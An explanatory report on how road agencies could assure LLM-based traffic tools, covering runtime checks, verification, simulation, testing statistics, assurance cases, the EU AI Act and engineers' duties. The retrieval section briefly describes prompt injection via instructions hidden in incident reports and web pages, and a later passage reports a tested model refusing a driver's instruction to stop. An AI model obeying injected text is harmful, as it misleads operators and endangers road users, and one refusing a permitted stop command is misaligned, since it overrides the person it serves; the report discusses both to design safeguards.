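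| Review | Waiting for the new plan | Errors missed in new plans | Total junction-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, in random order | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 4 × 208 = 832 | 3,332 |
| Quick, in random order | 50 × 10 = 500 | 8 × 208 = 1,664 | 2,164 |
| Slow, worst junctions first | 50 × 2.5 = 125 | 4 × 208 = 832 | 957 |

On these invented numbers, the quick review is safer than the slow one, even though it misses twice as many errors. People who complain about slow review are therefore partly right. But slow review is by far the safest option if engineers start with the 50 dangerous junctions. An agency won't know exactly which junctions those are, but it could identify many of them from crash records, complaints and speed surveys. The agency could also save time by checking every clearance interval but only a sample of the green times.

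For a diversion after a crash, even ten minutes may be too long, since in the ring road example the queue reached the fire station in eight. Engineers can do the slow part in advance by approving a set of diversion routes. The operator then only has to confirm that the reported location of the crash is correct and that no roadworks have started on the chosen route since the engineers last checked it.

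## Which technical methods can give assurance?

Ordinary software that checks each output against fixed limits gives the firmest assurance, because engineers can test the software thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. It cannot detect mistakes in its own data, such as an outdated speed. Other methods catch some of the errors it misses, and an assurance case (a structured argument backed by evidence) shows whether the methods together are good enough for a stated use.

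Suppose a supermarket opens beside a junction on a 45 mph road, and an LLM drafts a new timing plan with seven faults.

| Fault in the draft | Result | First method likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed of 4 feet per second, from an old manual | 15 seconds to cross a 60-foot road instead of about 17 | Retrieval from the current manual |
| Speed in mph in a formula that needs feet per second | A yellow of 2.75 seconds | Calculator |
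| Speed of 35 mph, from an old drawing | A yellow of 3.6 seconds instead of 4.3 | Runtime check |
| Buses can cancel the pedestrian phase any number of times | No limit on how long a pedestrian waits | Formal verification |
| Left-turn green of 10 seconds | Cars overflow the turning lane at busy times | Traffic simulation |
| Evening timings start at 7 pm | Long queues until the shop traffic eases at 9 pm | Shadow operation |
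| No allowance for a nearby care home | Slow walkers still in the road when the time runs out | Monitoring after release, or an engineer who knows the area |

### Retrieval from approved manuals

Retrieval software searches a manual and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. With the current American manual, the model should find a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second and raise the crossing time from 15 seconds to about 17. The agency has to remove old editions from the library, or the software may retrieve the old speed as well.

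A short program can also confirm that every clause the model quotes appears word for word in the approved edition. This catches invented clauses, but not omitted exceptions or real clauses applied to the wrong kind of road. Omissions accounted for most of the lost points in Azad and colleagues' tests, even with a good search tool.

Retrieval also creates a security risk, because a document can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Attackers can plant such text, which is known as prompt injection. Li and colleagues warn about instructions hidden in incident reports and web pages. They suggest giving the model as few permissions as possible and checking the details of every tool call. A library of approved manuals is fairly safe from prompt injection, but a control room also needs reports from the public, which are less safe.

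### Calculators and solvers

In this arrangement, the LLM chooses the inputs and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The program converts 35 mph to feet per second, which lengthens the yellow light from 2.75 to 3.6 seconds. That is still too short, because drivers on this road drive at 45 mph.

An optimiser can then choose the green times within written constraints, such as

g_i ≥ 7 and Σ (g_i + y_i + r_i) = 100

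Here g_i, y_i and r_i are the green, yellow and all-red times of phase i in seconds, and the full cycle lasts 100 seconds. If the phases in the LLM's draft add up to 104 seconds, the optimiser will reject them, but it cannot detect a constraint that someone forgot to include.

The studies that Li and colleagues review suggest that outside tools help a good deal. TransitGPT answers questions about bus and train timetables by writing code. Its accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 74 to 90 percent on 100 tasks when the model was given worked examples and could retry after seeing error messages. But code can answer the wrong question without producing an error message. In another system, ARS, an LLM writes programs that plan delivery routes, and separate code checks whether the routes obey the rules. On hard problems, 46.8 percent of its programs succeeded, compared with 15.2 percent for a general-purpose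 method. More than half still failed, which is tolerable as long as the checking code catches the failures.

### Confidence scores and a second model

A model can give a confidence score with its answer, or software can run the same request ten times and count how often the answers agree. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 90 percent are right nine times in ten. Repeated runs can reveal an error that comes from random sampling, such as an occasional "ninety" for "nineteen", but they would not reveal the 35 mph error, since every run would use the same outdated drawing.

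Li and colleagues recommend testing calibration on places and periods that the developers did not use. Even then, a score is better for deciding which plans to review first than for deciding which to skip. In the earlier batch of 1,000 plans, 20 were dangerous. If an engineer reviews only the 200 plans with the lowest scores, and those include 15 of the dangerous ones, the other five go out unchecked.

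The case for using a second LLM as a checker is also weak. VLMLight, a signal system that gives priority to emergency vehicles, uses one language agent to plan the signal phase and another to check whether it is legal. In a simulation of a junction in Songdo, emergency vehicles waited 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 22 seconds under a competing system, although other traffic took longer. These waiting times do not show how many illegal phases the checking agent stopped, and Li and colleagues say its rejections still need independent tests.

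Sabir and colleagues argue that a model should not verify a safety-critical action using only the reasoning that produced it. A different model with access to the speed survey might detect that 35 mph is wrong, but a simple program that compares that figure with the survey would detect it every time. A second LLM is more useful where nobody can write a rule, for example to detect that a caller's description of a crash contradicts the proposed response.

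### Runtime checks with a fallback

A runtime check is an independent program that tests each output against fixed limits before the output takes effect. Such a check is useful because an answer can look finished and still be invalid. In a route-planning test reported by Li and colleagues, a system built on a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro returned an answer to 84 percent of requests, but only 69 percent ended in a valid plan.

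Li and colleagues propose different checks for different tasks. The last column of the table adds examples of errors that could still get through.

| Output | Checks that Li and colleagues propose | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signal plan | Feasible phases, minimum times, no conflicting movements, an answer before the deadline, an approved fallback | A legal green that is too short for the queue |
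| Incident plan | No missing critical facts, compliance with procedure, available resources, explicit approval | A tow truck that the database shows as free but has broken down |
| Answer from a traffic database | Permission for the query, matching places and times, consistent numbers, fresh sources | A correct answer to a slightly different question |
| Public transport advice | Real connections, valid alerts, accessibility, permission to publish | A lift that failed ten minutes ago |
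| Traffic simulation | Correct syntax, physical plausibility, calibration, repeatable results, stated assumptions | An accurate model of the junction as it was last year |

Software can do only part of the work in some rows. For an incident plan, a program can confirm that the record includes a direction of travel and that the database lists a tow truck as free, but a person has to approve the plan.

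The data a check uses matter at least as much as its formula. To catch the 3.6-second yellow light, the check must take the approach speed from the agency's own survey, so that it calculates 4.3 seconds and rejects the plan. If it takes the speed from the model's output, it will also calculate 3.6 seconds and accept the plan. A check against a citywide minimum of 3 seconds would accept it too.

If the LLM's answer is rejected, the signal controller still needs a phase to run. In iLLM-TSC, an experimental signal system, the software gives the LLM up to three attempts to answer in the right format. If all three fail, it uses the phase chosen by a conventional learning controller. This deals with garbled answers, but Li and colleagues say the system still needs tests of whether the phases and timings are feasible and of what happens when an answer is late. VLMLight took 9.35 to 11.48 seconds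 to reason about a decision due within 13 seconds, and its developers did not measure how often it would miss that deadline.

A timing plan is less urgent, so the junction can keep its old one as a fallback. But a fallback is only safe for the road engineers designed it for. If the city has since widened the crossing from 48 feet to 60, the old pedestrian time is too short, so engineers should put the fallback through the same checks as the new plan.

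The check also needs to be able to block an output. The published algorithm for Virtual Traffic Police does not allow this. Sabir and colleagues want the safety monitor to work independently of the model when it rejects actions, starts the fallback and records what happened. The conflict monitor in the cabinet remains as a last, separate layer.

### Formal verification of stated properties

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. When the property does not hold, verification software usually finds a counterexample. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers checked that a neural network version did not give inconsistent alerts, using programs that solve large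 sets of logical conditions.

That network takes a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. An LLM accepts almost any text, so it is hard even to write down a property that covers all its inputs. Engineers can more easily verify the parts around the LLM, such as the controller's logic and the runtime check.

For the supermarket junction, an engineer might require that anyone who presses the pedestrian button gets a green within 200 seconds. The draft plan lets an approaching bus cancel the pedestrian phase for one cycle. The verification software would find that if buses arrive in three consecutive cycles, a pedestrian waits more than 300 seconds. Some people would give up and cross on red. A day of test traffic might never include this sequence. Engineers can fix the fault with a rule that buses may not cancel the phase in two consecutive cycles.

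A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, and it holds only if its assumptions are true. At Fox River Grove, engineers who assumed 25 seconds of warning could have proved that the bus had time to clear the tracks, but the railway had to guarantee only 20 seconds. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about image recognition. A proof that a network tolerates a tiny change in every pixel is little evidence of how it will perform in the rain.

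### Traffic simulation

A traffic simulator moves each vehicle according to rules for following, braking and changing lanes. Engineers run it many times with different random arrivals, which shows how queues at one place affect another place.

The optimiser worked from a count of 170 left turns an hour, or about 4.7 in each 100-second cycle. A 10-second green light lets about five cars through, so the plan looked adequate. But shoppers tend to arrive in bursts. In a simulated burst of 240 cars an hour, 6.7 cars arrive in each cycle and five leave. After six cycles, or ten minutes, ten cars are left over. At 25 feet each, they fill a 250-foot turning lane, and the next car stops in a lane where people drive at 45 mph.

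Simulators are much worse at finding a yellow light that is too short, because developers usually program simulated drivers to avoid collisions. A 3.6-second yellow might cause no crashes in the simulation. It could even improve the results slightly, since the 0.7 seconds it saves can go to a green.

A good average can also hide poor performance in dangerous situations. In one study that Li and colleagues review, control rules written by an LLM reduced average delay but handled emergencies less effectively than hand-written pre-emption rules. An agency should therefore simulate ambulances, slow pedestrians and broken detectors separately. Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the simulator represents the real setting well enough. For a junction, engineers could compare simulated queues with measured ones before testing the new plan.

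### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system runs on live data but its outputs do not take effect. Staff compare what it would have done with what happened. The traffic counts for the supermarket junction ended at 7 pm, so the LLM assumed the evening would be quiet, and the simulation covered only the hours in the counts. Live data would show that shop traffic continues until 9 pm, two hours after the plan switches to its evening timings.

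Live data have faults that tidy historical records do not. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe preparations for shadow operation with a digital twin of British airspace, a computer model that can take in data from the real airspace. They plan to raise a warning when the live data are too old, and to compare the live stream with historical data for the same period. Existing records have faults too, and some show an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. A road agency could easily have the same problem if its database showed a lane closure due to start at 9 pm as already in force.

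Shadow operation cannot show how people would react to a model's output, because they never see it. It can reveal that the model confuses northbound with southbound, but not whether its proposed diversion would have congested the parallel road. When the model and the operator disagree, staff also have to judge which choice was better, because it was not necessarily the operator's.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

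A staged release starts small, perhaps with one junction outside the rush hour and an engineer watching. The agency extends it only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. Staff should practise rollback (restoring the previous plan) before they need it.

The one live pilot in Li and colleagues' review tested Traffic-R1, an LLM-based signal system, at ten junctions. The system and manual control alternated weekly for six weeks, and the researchers measured queues in the weekday evening peak. Experts had to approve routine plans. The average queue was 31.3 with the system and 34.5 under manual control, about 9 percent shorter, although the researchers did not report the unit. They also did not adjust for differences in traffic between the weeks, so the system's actual effect may be smaller.

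A pilot of this size cannot show whether the system changes the risk of crashes. If each junction averages two injury crashes a year, ten junctions would have about one in total during the three weeks under the new system. Doubling the risk would raise that to about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agencies therefore need to monitor more frequent warning signs, such as cars entering on red, hard braking, and people still in the road when the crossing time ends.

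The last of these would reveal the seventh fault. The earlier methods all missed it because the 17 seconds follow from the manual's usual walking speed. A care home resident who walks at 3 feet per second would be 9 feet from the kerb when the time ran out. Monitoring finds this only after residents have been at risk, and only if the agency counts pedestrians as well as cars. An engineer who knew about the home could have found the fault from the design, before anyone was at risk.

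### Why thousands of successful tests prove so little

Suppose an agency wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent when p is 1 in 1,000:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The agency therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate. If one trial fails, the agency needs about 4,700 in total. At 40 minutes per plan, checking 3,000 plans would take one engineer 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

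Even one bad decision in 1,000 is a high rate for a junction that needs 2,880 decisions a day. Showing that the junction gets fewer than one bad decision a year would take more than 3 million trials with no bad decisions.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. The junction would produce 3,000 decisions in 25 hours, but they would share the same detectors, roadworks and weather. If it did not rain, they would provide almost no evidence of how the AI performs in rain. The limits of testing are an old problem in software safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper on validating software that must almost never fail.

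Testing the runtime check separately takes much less work than testing the whole system. Engineers can plant errors in 299 plans, and if the check catches all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors of that kind. If the model produces a dangerous plan one time in 50, fewer than 1 in 5,000 plans will be dangerous and get past the check. A test of the whole system would need 15,000 trials without a failure to show the same thing. As with tests of human reviewers, the planted errors must resemble real ones, including those caused by out-of-date data.

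### When the model or the road changes

Test results apply only to the versions of the model, prompt, search tool and road network that were tested. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage of their method for every update. Since cloud providers may change a model without notice, an agency can demand a fixed version in the contract and run the same test plans every night to look for sudden changes.

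A new model invalidates the 3,000 trials but not a proof about the runtime check, because the check does not depend on the model. A new turning lane can invalidate both. If it widens the crossing from 60 feet to 72, pedestrians need nearly 21 seconds to cross, but a check that still uses the old width will accept 17. The simulation and shadow results will also be based on the old layout.

Sabir and colleagues recommend writing down an operational envelope, the conditions in which the system may work. It covers the area, traffic and weather, the age of the data, the permitted actions, and the versions of the model and its tools. When something falls outside the envelope, the agency can return to its fallback until it has new evidence. Some changes are easy to miss because they don't appear on a junction's plan, such as a bridge closure ten miles away that sends lorries through the junction.

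### How an assurance case combines the evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. It lists its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. Engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a published method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

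1. Decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, allowing for other protections such as an operator.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can measure. "Keep lorries away from low bridges" might become "every lorry route has at least 15 feet of headroom throughout".
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it with new data, formal proof or both, independently of the developers.
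6. Install it, test the complete system, and monitor its errors and assumptions in use.

Each stage produces evidence for a standard pattern of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and lists 34 pieces of evidence.

The method fits LLMs imperfectly because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use and whose developers control the data. An agency that buys an LLM controls neither the data nor the training, so it cannot complete stages 3 and 4 in the usual way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn more broadly that general-purpose AI can go beyond what established assurance methods cover. One sensible response is to treat the LLM as unreliable and base the case on the parts that the agency controls.

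The sketch below does this for an LLM that proposes detours. The main claim is that the LLM's proposals do not create an unacceptable risk to road users in one named city. The LLM may choose only from routes that engineers have approved, and an operator must confirm each choice.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have identified how a detour could hurt people | A hazard review with the fire service and police | A hazard that nobody thought of |
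| The incident record has the right road and direction | Tests on past incidents, comparison with live speeds | Unusual wording, missing detectors |
| Software rejects any route that breaks a stated limit | Formal proof, planted errors | A wrong bridge height in the data |
| WEAKEST CLAIM: the closure database matches the roads at that moment | Inspectors' spot checks | Crews who start work without reporting it |
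| The route has room for the extra traffic | Simulation, live counts | More drivers follow the signs than expected |
| Operators reject most of the remaining bad proposals | Tests with planted errors | Less careful checking over time |
| Staff can withdraw a bad detour quickly | Timed drills, signs that expire automatically | Drivers who have already turned off |

U.S. DOT's *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024) supports starting with hazards. It says that agencies should identify, assess and reduce AI hazards before they threaten streets or airspace.

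The claim about closures is the weakest because two others depend on it and no test of the software can support it. Suppose inspectors visit 100 roadworks and find that four are missing from the database. Even a perfect route check would approve detours through those four, and a better model would not prevent this. The agency would do more good by making crews report when they start work and having the operator look at a camera on the route before changing the signs.

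*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that assurance cases are hard to review because they often run to hundreds of pages, and proposes using LLMs to help. An LLM may well find a claim with no evidence attached, but it cannot check actual road conditions, such as whether there are roadworks.

### Has anyone made such a case?

Nobody appears to have published a completed assurance case for a generative system that manages or designs roads. The nearest example in transport is Keane and colleagues' assurance case for the digital twin of British airspace, a joint project of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Developers use the twin to train and test AI air traffic controllers. It includes an LLM that generates traffic scenarios with a requested number of aircraft and conflicts.

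The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues divide this claim into arguments about the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the AI controllers, each depending on the one before. Every LLM that generates scenarios needs its own claim, so evidence for GPT-5 does not count for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the developers must show that the scenarios match the request, that users can control them well enough, and that the model can produce scenarios similar to real traffic.

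The twin is for training and development, so the case does not cover safety. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin even for those uses, and they present the case as an outline of the evidence they still have to produce. A companion paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), says it is unclear whether developers should assure the twin and the AI controllers separately or together, because the two may behave unexpectedly in combination. A city that links an LLM to a traffic simulator would have the same problem.

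The other published examples concern vehicles. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers models that drive. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) set out a safety argument for an LLM that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle controls, and state which claims lack enough evidence. They tested four models with 30 commands each. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some of the more capable ones took many seconds to respond. Even if a model had responded perfectly to all 30 commands, the test would have shown only that it fails less than about 10 percent of the time.

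## What do laws, official guidance and professional duties require?

Few laws require a road agency to make an assurance case before it uses generative AI. US guidance advises against letting LLMs make safety decisions but does not forbid it, and the European Union's main duties for AI in road traffic will not apply until December 2027. Engineers are already bound by their professional duties, whichever tool they use.

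### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, including traffic signals. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on using AI in operational technology, with partner agencies from their own and five other countries. Their examples of systems that can physically harm people include those that control dams or automate the flow of vehicle traffic. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

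Their main reason is reliability. An LLM can hallucinate, and an operator who acts on a false value may create a dangerous situation. They also list problems with AI in general. A model can become less accurate as conditions change, and staff may not be able to tell why it produced a particular output. False alarms distract operators. Some models respond too slowly for equipment with strict time limits, and HeraldLight, which takes nine seconds to answer, might be one of them.

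The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial systems into levels, to describe where each kind of AI usually belongs. The road equivalents below are approximate.

| Level | What it contains | Road equivalent | AI that the agencies expect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vehicle detectors, signal lamps | Mainly a source of data for predictive models |
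| 1 | Local controllers | The controller in the signal cabinet | Small predictive models trained in advance |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Software that coordinates one corridor | Predictive models that detect early signs of faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | A traffic management centre's main system | Predictive models, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning and engineering offices | LLMs and AI agents, possibly using data exported from the lower levels |

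A Caltrans engineer's use of an LLM to ask about old crash records belongs at the top of this table. Southwest Research Institute's interface connects an LLM to software at level 3, and HeraldLight made level 1 decisions, though only in simulation. The table describes typical uses, so it does not rule out an LLM at level 3, but it suggests that an agency needs a good reason to use one there.

For any AI that can affect equipment, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop. They also want thresholds that trigger a failsafe, returning the equipment to ordinary automation or manual operation. Data should flow out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so investigators can tell its actions from an operator's. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper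 advice, and should be able to switch AI features off.

A tool that drafts timing plans in an office could meet most of these recommendations. An LLM that chooses each green light would have difficulty meeting the first, since nobody can approve a decision every 30 seconds at hundreds of junctions. The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established tool would be enough before they try a more complex one. An established tool would often be enough for signal control, judging by how closely DynamicLight, which doesn't use a language model, matched HeraldLight.

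What counts as making a safety decision is less clear. Setting a traffic signal's yellow time clearly does. If an LLM drafts a diversion and an operator approves it, the operator makes the decision. But the agencies worry about hallucination partly because people may make bad decisions based on false information, and operator approval alone does little to address that concern.

These recommendations are not binding. NSA (2025), one of the American partners, says the guidance encourages owners and operators to follow them. If a city ignores them, a lawyer for an injured driver might still cite them as evidence of what a careful agency would have done.

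### When European law treats a traffic system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate road traffic. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that these components are included because their failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt society and the economy.

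The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble, the old wording was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

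Signal timing is hard to place under these provisions. A supplier may sell a timing optimiser purely to reduce delay, but if it can also shorten a yellow light, a malfunction could kill someone. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, the European association for transport technology, emphasises the exclusion for performance optimisation, but the exception to it matters more for an optimiser that can change clearance intervals. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar example among regulated products: software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently counts as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

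The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. Its examples for roads, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which is high-risk, and a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any changes, which is not. Applied to three kinds of generative system, the law and the draft point to these answers:

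| System | Probably high-risk? | Why | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that answers engineers' questions about the network | No | It changes nothing on the road | Staff use it for live safety messages |
| Optimiser that proposes new timing plans | Unclear | Its purpose is efficiency, but a wrong clearance interval endangers people | Independent software fixes every clearance interval and minimum green |
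| Controller that changes the lights | Yes | The draft names this use | The operator falls outside the legal category of "critical entity" |

Another of the Commission's examples, a live translation tool that helps a control centre and its drivers understand each other, is closer to a language model. The tool is high-risk because it contributes to the safety of public transport, even though it controls no equipment. An LLM can therefore be high-risk without operating a signal.

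An LLM that proposes diversions is harder to classify because it could fit either of two electricity grid examples in the draft. In the first, a system detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutting down part of the grid, and is high-risk. In the second, a system detects anomalies for an operator to check, and is not high-risk because it only adds to the operator's information.

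Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the category, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), because review does not change the system's purpose. The draft also treats linked AI systems as one system when their joint output influences a decision. A supplier that sold an LLM to select junctions, an optimiser to compute their timings and an agent to install the plans could not avoid the duties by classifying each part separately.

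The draft has one large gap. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a road-traffic system is high-risk under this heading only if its user is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. That directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work, which may well include many town councils. The same signal controller could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway network but not in a small town, even though a yellow light that is too short is just as dangerous there.

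The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Commission wrote them before the new definition became law. The final version should arrive by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

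### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, and show that it conforms to the Act before anyone uses it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions.

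The Act sets no maximum error rate. A provider could truthfully state a high accuracy for single timing values even if many plans contained an error. A buyer should ask for the accuracy of whole plans and, separately, of clearance intervals.

The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The city, as the "deployer", must assign human oversight to competent people. These duties require less than expert validation, so a system like Beijing's might comply if trained staff monitored it and could switch it off, even if no engineer checked a plan before it was used on the street.

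A generative system could probably meet these duties if its provider kept the model's version fixed and surrounded it with independent checks. Meeting them would be much harder with a general chatbot that a city connected to its signals, and the city would be responsible for doing so. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, with all of a developer's duties.

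The city would then need information that only the AI company holds. The amended Act requires that company, as the original provider, to hand over documentation, describe known failures and allow testing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A city should therefore read the original provider's terms before its engineers start building. Another clause requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model to agree in writing on technical help.

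Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the authorities publish these reports, they could supply some of the incident records that researchers lack.

### When the duties start

These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has already moved the date for road-traffic systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as vehicles, the date is 2 August 2028.

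The Act will apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that switches on an AI signal system in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before the duties apply. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change and end that grace period early.

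The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Engineers still have no official test for the robustness of a signal-timing model.

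The road-traffic category is also limited to management and operation, so an LLM that helps design a bridge beam probably falls outside it, although a bridge collapse could kill more people than a bad signal plan. Building codes and professional duties have to cover such design work.

### Functional safety: how rarely must a system fail?

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than physical equipment. Functional safety is an older engineering discipline that covers equipment people's safety depends on. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

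HeraldLight gave a bad answer in 0.16 percent of simulated decisions. At a junction that needs 120 decisions an hour, that is about 0.2 bad answers an hour. Most would be harmless, but even if only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate would be

0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002 dangerous failures per hour

That is 20 times the limit for the lowest level. Proving by testing alone that a model meets the limit would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years at one junction. Testing at 100 junctions would take about four months, if their failures were unrelated.

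An independent runtime check that misses no more than one dangerous answer in 100 would cut the rate to 0.000002 per hour, which is within the limit. The standard also requires a disciplined development process. Engineers can build the check that way, so they would claim the safety level only for the check and not for the LLM.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class using existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For the third, nobody can yet identify methods that would reduce the risk enough. A large commercial LLM seems to belong to the third class, because its buyer can't inspect the training or specify correct behaviour for every possible prompt.

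TR 5469 also considers how a system uses the AI. A model that performs a safety function needs far more evidence than one that engineers have separated from that function. A city can't move a commercial LLM into a better class, but it can prevent the LLM from affecting the clearance intervals. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The standards bodies have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would add them.

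American agencies can use the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards institute. The cybersecurity agencies also refer operators to it. The framework is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A generative system could satisfy it without meeting any particular failure rate, so it is more useful for organising risk management than for deciding whether a signal plan is safe.

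### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have done more to work out what evidence they would accept. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers AI that assists a person and AI that works in a team with a person, but not its third category, more autonomous systems. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and explain outputs in a way that suits the user.

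EASA wrote this guidance mainly for models that developers train for one task, such as recognising a runway. An LLM's supplier can't easily show that training text from the internet covers every situation a controller might face. Developers of a small model trained only on an airport's own records would have a better chance of showing this, but they would still have to show how the model responds to an unusual request.

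In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. An LLM with a fixed version belongs to the first group. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

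The AI Act will affect European aviation indirectly. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026). Aviation regulators also approve safety equipment before it flies. A city usually needs no such approval to change its traffic signal timings, so more of the responsibility falls on its own engineers.

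### What an engineer's seal means

In the United States, licensed engineers put a seal on final drawings and reports. The seal means the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, which state licensing laws generally define as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer may use software and assistants, but must understand the work well enough to answer for it. An engineer who seals a plan after only a quick look, a practice known as plan stamping, can lose their licence.

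The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has applied this rule to AI. In Case 24-2, an engineer used AI tools to write a report and to help prepare design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the design only at a high level, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board found that the engineer had failed to exercise responsible charge over the design, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself.

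The same reasoning applies to road design. An engineer who seals the design of a curve with a 643-foot radius has to know where the 45 mph design speed came from, and asking the model whether it is sure would not be enough. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly says that AI cannot replace an engineer's judgement or take over responsibility for the work.

An engineer who doesn't have enough time to check a timing plan properly cannot honestly claim responsible charge of it. The professional response is to refuse to approve the plan, though this is easier for a consultant with other clients than for a junior employee.

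Britain relies less on licences. Its 2015 construction safety regulations instead require designers to eliminate foreseeable risks, or reduce them, as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty is the same whether or not a designer uses an LLM.

Much traffic management is done without an engineer's seal. The operator who approves a diversion is usually not a licensed engineer, and states differ on which signal documents need a seal. These professional rules tend to help less when there is less time for review.

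### Who pays when an approved output is wrong?

No court appears to have decided a case about a road design or signal plan that generative AI drafted. General rules on negligence and defective products give some idea of how a court would decide one.

If the engineer approves the 3.6-second yellow on the 45 mph road and a driver who cannot stop in time hits another car, the injured person would probably sue the agency first. An American court would usually ask whether the engineer took reasonable care, and an engineer who never looked up the approach speed would have a weak defence. Saying that the model calculated the yellow time would not help much, because checking the speed was the engineer's job.

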